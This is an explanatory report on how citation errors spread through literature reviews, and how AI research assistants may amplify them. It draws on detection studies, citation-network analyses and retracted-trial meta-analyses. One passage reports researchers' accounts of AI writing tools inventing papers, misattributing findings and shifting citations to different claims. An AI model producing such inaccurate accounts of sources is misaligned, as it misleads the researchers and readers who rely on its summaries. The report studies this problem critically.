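# How errors compound when AI research assistants synthesize literature partly written by AI

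## How one literature review comes to rest on another

A literature review summarizes what earlier research has found on a question. It draws on primary studies, which are papers that report their own data, experiments or proofs. Reviews range from an expert's essay on a field to the systematic review, which follows a written protocol for finding and selecting primary studies, extracting their data and combining the results. Doctors, officials and scientists rely on reviews because nobody can read all the studies they cover. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, received 42,000 new papers in October 2026 alone.

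Researchers now give part of this reading to AI research assistants, which find, read and summarize papers, with or without a person checking each step. These assistants are built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) distinguishes assistants that work under close human direction from "agentic" systems that plan and carry out a whole sequence of research steps themselves. Either kind can write a literature review. King, who built Adam, a robot that made discoveries in yeast genetics, is enthusiastic about automated science but warns that such systems could also "automate error".

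Literature reviews are a particular worry because the output of one becomes the input of the next. An assistant's report goes online, another assistant finds it, and a mistake in the first report becomes part of the evidence for the second. Each such step of synthesis is a layer.

### One finding, four documents

Suppose a trial follows 120 adults over 65 with mild insomnia. Half take a daily walk for eight weeks, and they report falling asleep eleven minutes sooner than the others. The paper also reports that the benefit was gone three months later. A systematic review pools this trial with eight others and concludes that walking probably helps older adults with mild insomnia fall asleep a little sooner in the short term.

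Next, a clinic asks an AI research assistant whether exercise treats insomnia. The assistant turns the question into queries, searches databases or the open web, and selects a few of the documents it finds, often based on a title and abstract. It extracts the details it needs from each one, such as who took part and how large the effect was. It then summarizes each document in a sentence or two and combines the summaries into an answer. It answers, "Exercise helps people with insomnia fall asleep sooner", and cites the systematic review. The clinic puts the answer and citation on its website.

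A year later, an automated review of sleep treatments finds the trial, the systematic review and the clinic's page. It reports that three sources agree, even though the trial is one of the nine in the systematic review and the clinic's page is based only on that review. Along the way, "walking" has become "exercise", "older adults" has become "people", and the three-month follow-up is no longer mentioned.

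### Five kinds of error

Several different things can go wrong in such a sequence, and the same invented case can illustrate them.

- A nonexistent reference is a citation to a work that nobody wrote. *Example: the clinic's page cites a 2021 trial of evening walks in Osaka that never took place.*
- An unsupported citation points to a real work that does not say what the author cites it for. *Example: the page cites the walking trial as proof that exercise reduces the use of sleeping pills, which the trial did not measure.*
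- A dropped qualification removes a limit that the original finding carried. *Example: "adults over 65 with mild insomnia" turns into "people with insomnia".*
- Omitted contrary evidence is a relevant finding on the other side that the synthesis leaves out. *Example: two trials found no benefit from walking, and the page mentions neither.*
- One study counted twice is a single body of data that enters as two pieces of evidence. *Example: the automated review lists the trial and the systematic review that contains it as separate confirmations.*

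Researchers who use these tools already know the first three from experience. For *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration*, Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight academics, from doctoral students to faculty, who use AI in their writing. Participants described models that invented papers and misattributed findings. They also described a subtler problem. After a model rewrote a paragraph, a citation might sit beside a different claim from the one it had supported, or some technical nuance might be lost. One participant, who checked the model's references by pasting each title into Google Scholar, said of the tool, "I wish I could trust it, but I can't." Eight interviews are enough to show that these errors happen, but not to estimate how often.

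The five errors differ in how hard they are to catch. Looking up the title will usually expose a nonexistent reference, and reading the cited paper will expose an unsupported citation or a dropped qualification. Omitted evidence and double counts are harder to catch, because every sentence in the review may be true and every citation sound. A checker has to repeat the search to find omitted evidence, and has to compare the lists of studies in each cited review to find a double count. An error matters more when it affects a critical claim, which is one whose falsity would change the conclusion of the review that uses it.

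### Three effects under one word

When people say that errors "compound" in the literature, they may mean any of three things. A claim can lose a little accuracy at each retelling, as the walking result did. One error can spread to many documents because their authors read the same faulty source. And repetition can create false confidence when a reader counts ten documents with the same claim as ten pieces of evidence.

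A false statement can spread without being distorted, as when two hundred papers copy it word for word. A true statement can also seem better supported than it is, if a dozen reviews that appear to confirm one another all rest on a single small trial. These problems need different remedies. Going back to the primary study corrects a distorted claim, but it does not fix the other documents that already repeat the error. A reader can also verify every citation in a dozen reviews without noticing that they all lead to the same trial of 120 people.

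### The simplest model of a chain

The first of these effects has an easy piece of arithmetic attached to it. Let *p* be the probability that a layer passes a claim on intact, given that the claim reached it intact. After *n* layers the claim is still intact with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.95, five layers give

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

so almost a quarter of claims arrive damaged, although every layer taken alone looked rather good. (The 0.95 is a round number for illustration; nobody measured it.) The result is sensitive to *p*. At 0.99, about 95% of claims survive five layers, and at 0.90 only 59% do. A conclusion that needs three critical claims, each of which has come through its own five layers at 0.95, has all three intact with probability 0.46, if they fail independently.

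The model is useful mainly for seeing what it leaves out, and the most hopeful omission is correction. Suppose each layer also repairs one in five of the damaged claims that reach it. Then 85% of claims are intact after five layers instead of 77%, and the share levels off at 80% however long the chain grows. But once "over 65" has been dropped, a layer that reads only the previous summary can't restore it unless a person or system goes back to the original trial.

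The model also has only one document per layer, so it cannot represent an error spreading across several reviews in the same layer. If twenty reviews each rely on a source with a 5% chance of being wrong, on average one review will be wrong, whether they use twenty separate sources or all use the same one. With separate sources, though, most of the other reviews will probably contradict a mistaken one. With a shared source, there is a 95% chance that none is wrong and a 5% chance that all twenty are wrong and agree with each other.

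When errors within a single chain are not independent, the simple formula underestimates how many claims survive. If half of all claims always survive and the other half survive each layer with probability 0.90, the average survival rate at the first layer is still 0.95, but about 80% of claims remain after five layers. In the extreme case, the first layer breaks 5% of claims and later layers break none, so 95% remain. Across several chains, dependence is harmful because two assistants built on similar models may drop the same qualification from the same paper, and their agreement is then very weak evidence that they reported the paper correctly.

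### How much of the literature AI now writes

All this matters more because assistants read text written by AI as well as by people. Researchers have measured how much of the text is AI-written in several ways. Their estimates differ widely because some count sentences, some count passages and some count whole papers in which a model wrote or edited any of the text.

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of sentences that a language model substantially altered, not counting corrections of spelling and grammar. It compares word frequencies in 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024 with the frequencies typical of human and of AI-altered text. By the end of that period, the estimated share was 22.5% in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics abstracts. The method gave 2.4% for computer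 science in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, which is a fair indication of its background error.

Those figures are now two years old. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimate that 52% of biomedical papers contained some AI-assisted writing in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. They listed words that became unusually common after 2022, projected each word's earlier trend forward, and attributed the excess to AI. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, while the earlier trend predicted 33%. If *q* is the observed share and *h* the share expected from human writers, the proportion of AI-assisted papers must be at least (*q* − *h*)/(1 − *h*), which here is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. They raise this lower bound by using sets of many such words, and take the highest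 reliable value as their estimate.

Saad and Ting (2026) found a serious problem with applying this calculation to full papers. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, they tried it on full-length astronomy papers, using words like "galaxy" and "redshift" that language-model use should not make more common. The result should have been roughly zero, but it was 51%. They attribute the error to document length, so the 89% figure deserves some caution. The estimates that Holzwarth and colleagues made from 255-word extracts are probably safer. Those were 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections, again in December 2025.

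Saad and Ting's own method counts marker words relative to a paper's length and calibrates the count on 392 papers whose authors declared that they had used a model. It puts model use at 54% of astronomy papers for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026. The 2025 estimate falls to 36% under the least favorable assumptions and rises to about 80% if human vocabulary stopped drifting in 2020. Authors disclosed model use in only 0.81% of papers from 2025.

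Nearly every declaration of model use that Saad and Ting read mentioned grammar, clarity or language editing, and they stress that their figure is not the fraction of papers a model wrote. Editing was also more common than drafting in an earlier survey. Of the 5,229 researchers who answered in spring 2024, 28% had used a model to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft, according to a table in Holzwarth and colleagues.

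More recent evidence suggests that use has moved well past polishing. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026), in *SnapJudge*, trained a detector on passages from papers written before ChatGPT, paired with AI versions of the same passages. They set it to flag only about one human passage in 10,000. In August 2026 it flagged 23.1% of prose passages and 17.6% of proofs in arXiv mathematics papers. This type of detector also flags some human text that a model has only polished, so they built another with a separate category for polishing. In recent arXiv papers it classed at most 1.1% of text segments as polished in any month, and up to 31.1% as generated. That result surprised them, and there is reason to doubt it, because their examples of polished text came from a single rewrite with a single prompt. The detector may well class text edited more heavily over several rounds as generated. Commercial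 detectors are worse at telling polished text from generated text. Karr, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that commercial detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of abstracts that had received only light AI edits.

Even a reliable detector would show only whether AI wrote the text, and a mathematician can work out an argument and then have a model write it up. The best evidence of whether AI contributed to the claims is what authors acknowledge. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, published by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the share of arXiv mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Any authors who didn't disclose their AI use would make the true number higher. AI also advanced unusually fast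 in mathematics in 2026, so the 6% is a poor guide to medicine or psychology.

Even polishing, the milder use, can harm a chain of reviews. Participants in Nogueira and colleagues' study complained that it moved citations and blurred meanings. Liang and colleagues also found more AI-altered text in abstracts, introductions and related-work sections than in methods and experiments. Authors describe other people's findings in those sections, and an assistant looks there first when deciding what to read.

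Review papers show more signs of AI writing than other papers do. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) found that the number of computer science surveys on arXiv had been growing exponentially. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting unpublished reviews and position papers in that field, blaming AI-generated submissions. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, checked arXiv's claim using titles and abstracts. For 2025, a commercial detector flagged 43.3% of computer science reviews and 23.3% of other papers, while a method based on word frequencies gave 28.2% and 18.9%. But reviews are a small part of the total. They estimate that computer science had almost six AI-generated papers of other kinds for every AI-generated review, so an assistant that excluded reviews would still encounter most of the AI-written text.

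## Two scientific claims that gained authority through citation alone

Citation chains grew long and unreliable well before language models existed, and researchers have mapped two of them in detail. One concerns a muscle disease, and the other concerns irrigation's share of the world's food production and water use. In both cases, a claim came to look like settled fact although very few of the documents that repeated it contained any data on it.

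### Beta amyloid in muscle

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that gradually weakens the muscles. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. From the early 1990s, papers proposed that the muscle fibers of myositis patients also produce beta amyloid, and that the protein injures the fibers. At least 200 journal articles later presented this idea as likely or established.

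Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, investigated the basis for the belief. He searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for English-language articles that might mention beta amyloid or its precursors in connection with muscle disease. Of the 766 he found, 242 made a statement about the claim. He recorded each statement and the papers it cited, noted which papers had relevant experimental data, and classed every citation as supportive, neutral or critical. The resulting network contained 242 papers and 675 citations. A second researcher checked 17% of the papers, including every one with primary data.

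An algorithm like those search engines use to rank web pages then identified the ten most authoritative papers. All ten supported the claim, but only four had data from patients' muscles. Those four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

Greenberg describes three mechanisms that produced this authority. The first is citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Six papers had data that weakened or contradicted the beta amyloid claim. Three of them, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. Of these patients, 28 had no affected muscle fibers and the other seven had at most five each, in biopsies that typically contain thousands. Yet 94% of the 214 citations to primary data went to the four supportive papers, roughly fifty per paper, while the six critical papers received 6%, or about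 two each. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones. One of the two was never cited again by the laboratory's own researchers, though they cited other primary data on beta amyloid 104 times.

This kind of neglect can be unintentional. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on bias in research, the speaker recalls citing three twin studies showing that language disorders are strongly heritable. For a year or two, the speaker left out a fourth study that disagreed, despite having worked with its authors, and noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review.

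To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement came with a citation to the equivalent contrary work available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six neglected papers became authorities.

Amplification is the growth of a claim's support through citations to papers that have no data on it. In the beta amyloid network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, to 636, while supportive citation paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. A path is any unbroken run of citations, so if A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. A review that cites ten papers and is cited by twenty later ones adds 30 citations but 230 paths. In this network, 63% of all paths ran through one review, and 95% ran through four reviews by the same research group. The contrary view had 21 citations and 28 paths.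 Path counts exaggerate how much support a claim has, but they are a good way to find the few documents a checker should read first.

Invention is the creation of a fact by citation alone. One paper suggested that certain beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come before other muscle damage. Some version of this claim appeared in 27 papers. Of the 37 citations they gave for it, nine led to papers that did not address timing, which Greenberg calls dead ends. A related distortion began with a paper that found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and within ten years their citations had grown into 7,848 supportive paths.

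The same habits appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded proposals that mentioned the claim and received nine, eight of which contained biased or invented support. In one, the applicants justified their focus on beta amyloid by calling its accumulation "an early event in the disease". They cited two papers for this, although it was stated as a hypothesis in one and as likely in the other.

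None of this shows that the claim was false, and Greenberg ran no experiments to test it. But later work has gone against it. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) argue in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that inflammation comes before the degeneration. DisMech, an online database of disease mechanisms, now lists the beta amyloid model as overturned. Its entry, *Inclusion Body Myositis*, adds that an old hypothesis may keep more supporting than refuting citations simply because the support had decades to build up.

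### Forty percent of crops, seventy percent of water

The second case involves the familiar claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the fresh water people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, traced both claims through documents going back to 1966. They searched a full-text database for the numbers near words like "irrigation" and "global", and checked whether each result made the claim. They then added every source that those documents cited for it, and the sources of those sources. The resulting citation networks had 764 documents and 660 citations for the crop claim, and 2,926 documents and 2,803 citations for the water claim.

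Next the team sorted the documents into four groups: those that produced their own data or calculations, those that cited another document for the number, those that stated it without a source, and those that others had cited for the number but that did not contain it. The team could then follow each chain of citations to its final document and see what it contained. Much of this work required careful reading, which machine-readable records of claims could reduce.

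In the food network, 40% of paths ended in a document that did not contain the claim, and another 40% ended in one that stated it without data or a source. For water, both figures were 30%. Puy and colleagues therefore put the share of paths without empirical support at about 80% for food and 60% for water. A further 11% ended in documents they could not obtain. Only about 1.5% of the documents cited for the numbers had original data. At least six documents cited the United Nations' 2014 World Water Development Report for the 40% figure, although the report does not contain it.

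These percentages are less precise than they look. The formula in the paper's methods section divides the number of documents that lead to an unsupported endpoint by the total number of documents, so it measures a share of documents, not paths. A document that cites two sources can lead to both kinds of endpoint, in which case adding the two shares counts it twice. The 1.5% does not depend on this formula and is stronger evidence that the numbers have little support.

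The irrigation numbers also spread differently from the beta amyloid claim. The myositis papers averaged almost three citations each for their claim, and a few reviews by one group linked them. The irrigation documents averaged fewer than one, and most cited one source or none. Authors usually gave the number in the first lines of an introduction to show that their topic mattered.

The earliest primary source in the food network is a 1970s book by L'vovich, who projected that irrigation would have to supply 40% of the world's grain in 2000. The projection did not cover other crops, and only one document in the network cites it. The most cited source for both numbers is Aquastat, a database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its data on irrigated grain have covered just 47 countries since 1995, none of them in Europe or the Americas, and nearly all the values are imputed.

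The wording also changed along the way. A hedged statement became definite in about 9% of paths, as when "40–45%" became "40%", and a definite claim became vaguer in about 8%. Some authors also changed "withdrawals" to "consumption", which is a more serious error because much of the water that farmers withdraw flows back into rivers and aquifers, while consumed water does not.

Puy and colleagues recalculated both numbers from the available datasets and models. For wheat and maize, the irrigated share ranged from 18% to 50%, and 80% of their simulations gave less than 40%. The 40% is therefore probably too high, although two grains are an imperfect test of a claim about all crops. The share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, with 95% of simulations between 70% and 85%, so the 70% is reasonable and, if anything, low. A badly sourced claim can still be roughly right, and tracing a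 citation to a dead end shows only that this citation is no evidence for the claim.

The weak sourcing of the 70% figure still matters because others rely on it. The World Bank uses it to argue for moving water from farms to cities and industry, and a widely used computer model of the land surface takes it as an input.

### Copied references

People who cite a report for a number it does not contain are probably often copying someone else's citation. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) used misprints to estimate how often authors copy references from other papers. A 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had 4,301 citations by late 2002, and 196 of them gave a wrong volume, page or year. Those 196 contained only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Coincidence is a poor explanation, because even if that error accounted for one misprint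 in fifty, it should have appeared only about four times.

Let *T* be the total number of misprints and *D* the number of distinct ones. At least *T* − *D* of the authors who misprinted the reference must have copied it. If the other *D* all went to the original, the share who did so is *D*/*T* = 45/196, or about 23%. But people can also make a new mistake while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. Each new author finds the paper in someone else's reference list. With probability *R* the author takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the list. In both cases there is the same small chance of a new misprint. With *N* citations in total, this leads to

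*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*)

which is 0.22 for the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper. For the twelve physics papers they studied, the formula gives values from 0.11 to 0.58. After further corrections and simulations they conclude that authors copy 70–90% of citations.

That conclusion depends heavily on the model, and Simkin and Roychowdhury discuss several of its weaknesses in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*. Some authors repeated their own earlier misprints, and allowing for this raises the first estimate of *R* from 23% to 29%. When they checked 88 misprints against the original articles, 16 were errors in the citation database. The model also assumes that everyone finds a paper through another paper's references. If some people find it directly, the average share of citers who consulted the original rises from 20% to about 33% in the physics journal they used as an example.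 The twelve papers were all famous, because ordinary papers attract too few misprints to analyze. The evidence for widespread copying is good, but the 70–90% figure is an estimate for famous physics papers two decades ago.

An author might also read a paper but copy its reference details from somewhere handier. Simkin and Roychowdhury think this is uncommon but concede that they cannot prove it. Their first paper, *Read before you cite!*, nevertheless stated that only about 20% of citers read the original, and explained in a footnote that a "reader" was anyone who had consulted a trusted source for the reference. A 2026 paper on software for verifying citations, *sciwrite-lint*, reports the result without these caveats, as a finding that authors copy 70–90% of citations "without reading the original".

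Some evidence of copying does not depend on a model. Simkin and Roychowdhury recount a case in which two sociologists introduced three distortions when they quoted a passage from a book. Six of the seven later papers that cited them and quoted the passage reproduced all three distortions. *Citation sentence reuse behavior of scientists* (2017) found about 26,000 computer science articles in which at least one passage describing a cited work was identical to a passage in another paper. Authors who copy such a passage adopt someone else's interpretation of the source along with the reference.

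*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) describes a citation analysis of 51 studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Fourteen of them cited a 1944 lecture that had almost nothing to do with the operation. The lecture's title would not bring it up in a literature search, so Treasure concludes that authors must have taken the reference from other papers. The only comparative study, which questioned whether the operation worked, received two citations.

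### How a false claim can become an accepted fact

Copying helps to explain how claims spread. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical model to study why contrary results do not stop the false ones. In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly. A test supports a false claim with probability *α* and fails to support a true one with probability *β*. Researchers publish every positive result, but each negative result only with probability *ρ*.

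Readers see only the published results and update their belief in the claim by Bayes' rule, as though every result had been published. They accept the claim as fact once they think it is almost certainly true, and reject it once they think it is almost certainly false.

With *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.4, each published positive multiplies the odds that readers assign to the claim by (1 − *β*)/*α* = 12, and each published negative multiplies them by *β*/(1 − *α*), or about 0.42. If readers start at even odds and require 99.9% certainty, three positives in a row are enough.

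If the claim is false and *ρ* is 0.1, only 5% of experiments support it, but 34% of published results do because so many negative results stay unpublished. On the logarithmic scale, where gains and losses of belief add up, the average published result raises belief in the false claim when *ρ* is 0.1 and lowers it when *ρ* is 0.2. This agrees with Nissen and colleagues' finding that, at these error rates, false claims are likely to become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. Their best real-world comparison comes from 74 registered antidepressant studies. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative ones as negative, and presented another five negative studies as positive.

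In the model, demanding more evidence before accepting a claim does not help when too few negative results are published, because more studies then move belief further in the wrong direction. When *α* is 0.25 and *ρ* is below about 0.3, stricter standards even make readers more likely to accept a false claim. Publishing more negative results does help, especially for claims that are close to acceptance. Journals may already do this to some extent, since a failure to confirm a widely held belief is surprising. True claims are rarely rejected in the model, because the bias toward publishing positive results favors them.

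The model leaves out citation, and its readers see every published result. The beta amyloid case suggests defining *ρ* more broadly, as the chance that a negative result reaches a reader relative to a positive one. Researchers published the six contrary papers, but each received about 4% as many citations as each supportive one. If citations roughly track what people read, *ρ* in this case is well under the 20% threshold. An AI research assistant that ranks papers by citation count would have the same bias, even if its database included every contrary paper.

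### How often ordinary citations fail

Networks built around a single claim cannot give a general error rate. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025) provides a good estimate for medicine. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that compared statements in the medical literature with the sources cited for them. Of about 32,000 statements, 16.9% misrepresented their source in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

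About half of these errors were major, affecting 8.0% of all statements. Major errors are the closest match to what this report calls unsupported citations. For example, one paper made a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Minor errors affected 7.8% of statements, such as a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In the studies that looked for indirect citations, 5.3% of statements cited a document that only cited the finding, often a review, which added a layer between the statement and the original source. An accurate citation can still lead to a bad source, such as a retracted trial.

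The 16.9% is an average of very different results, and a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. The average also depends on whether errors are divided by the number of statements or the number of references. Authors often cite the same reference for several statements, and 22 of the studies reported only the number of references, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of statements. Those studies average 12.7% errors, against 21.5% in the rest. Baethge and Jergas's earlier meta-analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), put the total at 25.4%, but the same 28 studies give 17.0% under the new method, so the change in method explains the apparent improvement. The error rate has been flat since the 1980s.

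The statements date from 1984 to 2022, so the figures reflect nearly all human writing. An AI research assistant with 8% unsupported citations would do about as well as medical authors, provided that the checkers used similar standards. That rate is too high for a long chain, because if every layer damaged 8% of the claims it passed on, only 66% would survive five layers under the simple formula from the previous section. The real loss is probably smaller, since a claim can survive a bad citation, as the 70% figure for water did.

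### How typical the two claims are

The two claims are not a random sample. Greenberg chose beta amyloid because the belief shaped research and treatment trials, and Puy and colleagues chose numbers that almost everyone repeated and nobody seemed to have checked. Few people would read hundreds of papers to trace a claim they thought well founded. The two networks show how much authority a weakly supported claim can gain through citation, but not how many accepted claims are like this. The baseline suggests that these two claims are worse than average. Nine of the 37 citations for the claim about timing (24%) were dead ends, compared with a major error rate of 8% for citations in medicine generally. Greenberg thinks that many widely repeated biomedical beliefs rest on sound data.

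His method has also shown more mixed citation patterns elsewhere. In *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, Leng (2018) examined 62 reviews from 1969 to 1984 that discussed four trials of fat-controlled diets for people with heart disease. One trial supported the diets and three did not. Of the 28 reviews that favored the diets, 23 cited only the supportive trial. But the other 34 reviews were neutral or opposed, and the three unsupportive trials together received 64 citations, compared with 57 for the supportive one. Anyone who read widely would have noticed the disagreement, although someone who read only two or three favorable reviews could easily have missed it.

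Fields also correct themselves, sometimes slowly. Nissen and colleagues cite an evolutionary biology hypothesis that more symmetrical animals are more attractive or mate more successfully. The first papers all reported strong effects, and negative findings became more common as the idea gained acceptance. In lung surgery, doubts about the evidence led to a randomized trial, which was recruiting patients in Britain and Europe when Treasure wrote in 2014.

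## Retracted trials in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines

Journals retract papers, or withdraw them from the scientific record, often because of problems with the data. Retractions are supposed to stop errors from spreading, and they also make the damage easier to measure. Nobody can work out how much each unsupported citation added to the belief in beta amyloid, but researchers can find the reviews that used a retracted clinical trial's numbers and recalculate the results without them.

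In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (VITALITY Study I), Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined how all the retracted randomized trials they could find affected systematic reviews and clinical guidelines.

### Following 1,330 trials forward

The team screened 12,542 records from the Retraction Watch database, which tracks retractions, and identified 1,330 retracted trials in humans. They then searched Google Scholar and Scopus for papers that cited these trials and found 82,398 citations. The citing papers included 847 systematic reviews that had used a retracted trial in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Together, these reviews contained 4,095 affected meta-analyses.

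The search found meta-analyses that used data from only 312 of the 1,330 trials (23.5%). The remaining trials may have misled readers in other ways.

Sixty student volunteers, in two groups working separately, copied the data behind each meta-analysis. The team first repeated the published calculation with the same data and method, and continued only if the result matched the published one to within about 0.01. The results matched for 3,902 meta-analyses. The team then removed the retracted trials from these and repeated the calculation with the remaining trials.

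| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The effect switched direction | 8.4% | 392 |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% | 692 |
| Either of these | 20.6% | 866 |
| Both of these | 3.9% | 218 |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% | 659 |

The shares are slightly lower than simple division would give because Xu and colleagues adjusted for trials and reviews that appear in many meta-analyses. They also counted a result as changed if removing the retracted trials left no trials. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted, so removing them left no evidence rather than evidence pointing the other way. These cases may account for most of the 218 that changed in both respects.

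A smaller study by Graña Possamai and colleagues, summarized on the medical reference site GPnotebook, found less change. Of 173 meta-analyses with at least one retracted study, 18 (about 10%) gained or lost statistical significance without the retracted work.

### Why small meta-analyses suffered most

In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the trials' results. Let *m* be that average, *y* the result of the retracted trial and *s* the trial's share of the total weight. Removing the trial moves the average by

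(*m* − *y*) × *s*/(1 − *s*)

If all trials in a meta-analysis have equal weight, removing one of twenty moves the estimate by a nineteenth of the gap between that trial's result and the original average, while removing one of four moves it by a third. The smaller meta-analysis also loses a larger share of its data, so its result becomes less precise and may lose significance for that reason alone.

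Xu and colleagues found that the odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of ten studies as for those of twenty or more. Results about harms switched direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% versus 8.0%), probably because harms are rarer and fewer trials report them.

One example is a 2014 review that compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene. Across four trials, women who took letrozole developed 0.40 fewer dominant follicles on average, with a confidence interval from 1.68 fewer to 0.89 more. Without the one retracted trial, they developed 0.20 more, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.23 more. A 2019 guideline on unexplained infertility drew on this review when it advised against offering drugs like letrozole on their own, on the grounds that they were no better than clomiphene. The new result doesn't show that the advice was wrong,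 because it concerns follicles rather than pregnancies.

### Possible reach and typical outcome

To see what reached doctors, the team searched for guidelines that used the 68 reviews containing the 218 most heavily affected meta-analyses. They found 157 documents issued between 2009 and 2025. Of these, 89 were clinical practice guidelines and the others were mostly consensus and position statements.

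Xu and colleagues summarize the spread as about three reviews per retracted trial and about three guidelines per review. These averages can't be multiplied to show that a bad trial typically corrupts nine guidelines, because they describe different, selected groups. The first covers only the 312 trials that reached a meta-analysis (847/312 is 2.7). Across all 1,330 trials, the average is 0.64 reviews per trial. The second covers only the 68 worst-affected reviews. Dividing 157 guidelines by 68 reviews gives 2.3, although the average would be higher if some guidelines used several of the reviews. The team did not check whether guidelines used the other 779 reviews.

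The most common outcome for a retracted trial is that it never enters a meta-analysis. If it does, there is about a four in five chance that the result keeps both its direction and its significance. The "three and three" figure shows how far an error can spread once it has entered a review and changed the answer.

Guidelines can also cite a distorted review without using the distorted part. A 2006 review of drugs against nausea after surgery pooled 19 trials that compared droperidol with granisetron, and found nausea 36% more common with droperidol. Sixteen of those trials are now retracted, and the remaining three show no clear difference. A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use this result. All eight of the review's trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness are also now retracted. The guideline was more vulnerable to these retractions, because it called the safety of anti-nausea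 drugs "well established" and gave the existence of valid meta-analyses as a reason.

### Objections to the study

In *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, a response published in The BMJ, He, Zhai and Zhang note that guideline panels weigh the certainty of the evidence along with clinical context and patients' values, so one flawed trial may not affect a recommendation. They would also give more weight to a changed result about deaths than to one about a minor outcome. But they warn that a false result can steer later research and funding in the wrong direction, which the counts do not capture.

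Another respondent in The BMJ's *All rapid responses* (2025) argues that some loss of significance is expected when a meta-analysis has fewer trials, and is more worried by the changes in direction and size. This is a fair criticism of the 16% figure. Removing sound trials at random from the same meta-analyses would show how much of the change comes from having less data rather than from bad data.

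Xu and colleagues compare trials retracted over data problems with trials retracted for other reasons, and report similar rates of change in both groups. That would support the objection, but the figures for the second group are identical to those for all results about benefits, including the confidence intervals. The second group is much smaller than the full set, so its intervals should be wider. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison can't show whether the objection is right.

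The same respondent's main complaint is that untrustworthy trials that haven't been retracted are a bigger problem than retracted ones. The response cites estimates suggesting that 25–40% of randomized trials are too untrustworthy to use in a review, and journals have retracted few of them. A different group of respondents reports notifying journals in July 2019 of serious concerns about 172 trials by one research team. More than five years later, journals had retracted 22 of the 157 trials that appear in the database Web of Science. Reviews, guidelines and consensus statements had cited those 22 trials 289 times and the other 135 trials 1,989 times, or about 13 and 15 citations per trial respectively. If the concerns are justified, a reviewer who excludes only retracted trials will still accept most of that team's untrustworthy ones.

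### What happens after a retraction

Retractions often come too late to keep a trial out of a review. Half of the trials in VITALITY had been in print for more than 21 months when journals retracted them. But late retraction doesn't explain every case, since 38% of the 847 reviews came out after at least one trial they used had been retracted.

Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews*, checked whether reviews that cite retracted trials get corrected. They found 335 reviews and 25 guidelines that cited at least one of 98 retracted trials, and looked for corrections on each one's web page.

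Among reviews and guidelines that had used a trial in their synthesis before its retraction, 6 of 130 reviews (5%) and 2 of 18 guidelines (11%) had corrected their results. The median delay between retraction and correction was 962.5 days (about 2.6 years), though a median based on eight corrections is not very stable. Another 86 reviews and guidelines had used a trial that was already retracted, and 77 of them gave no warning. Typically, more than two years had passed since the retraction, and none of the 77 later issued a correction.

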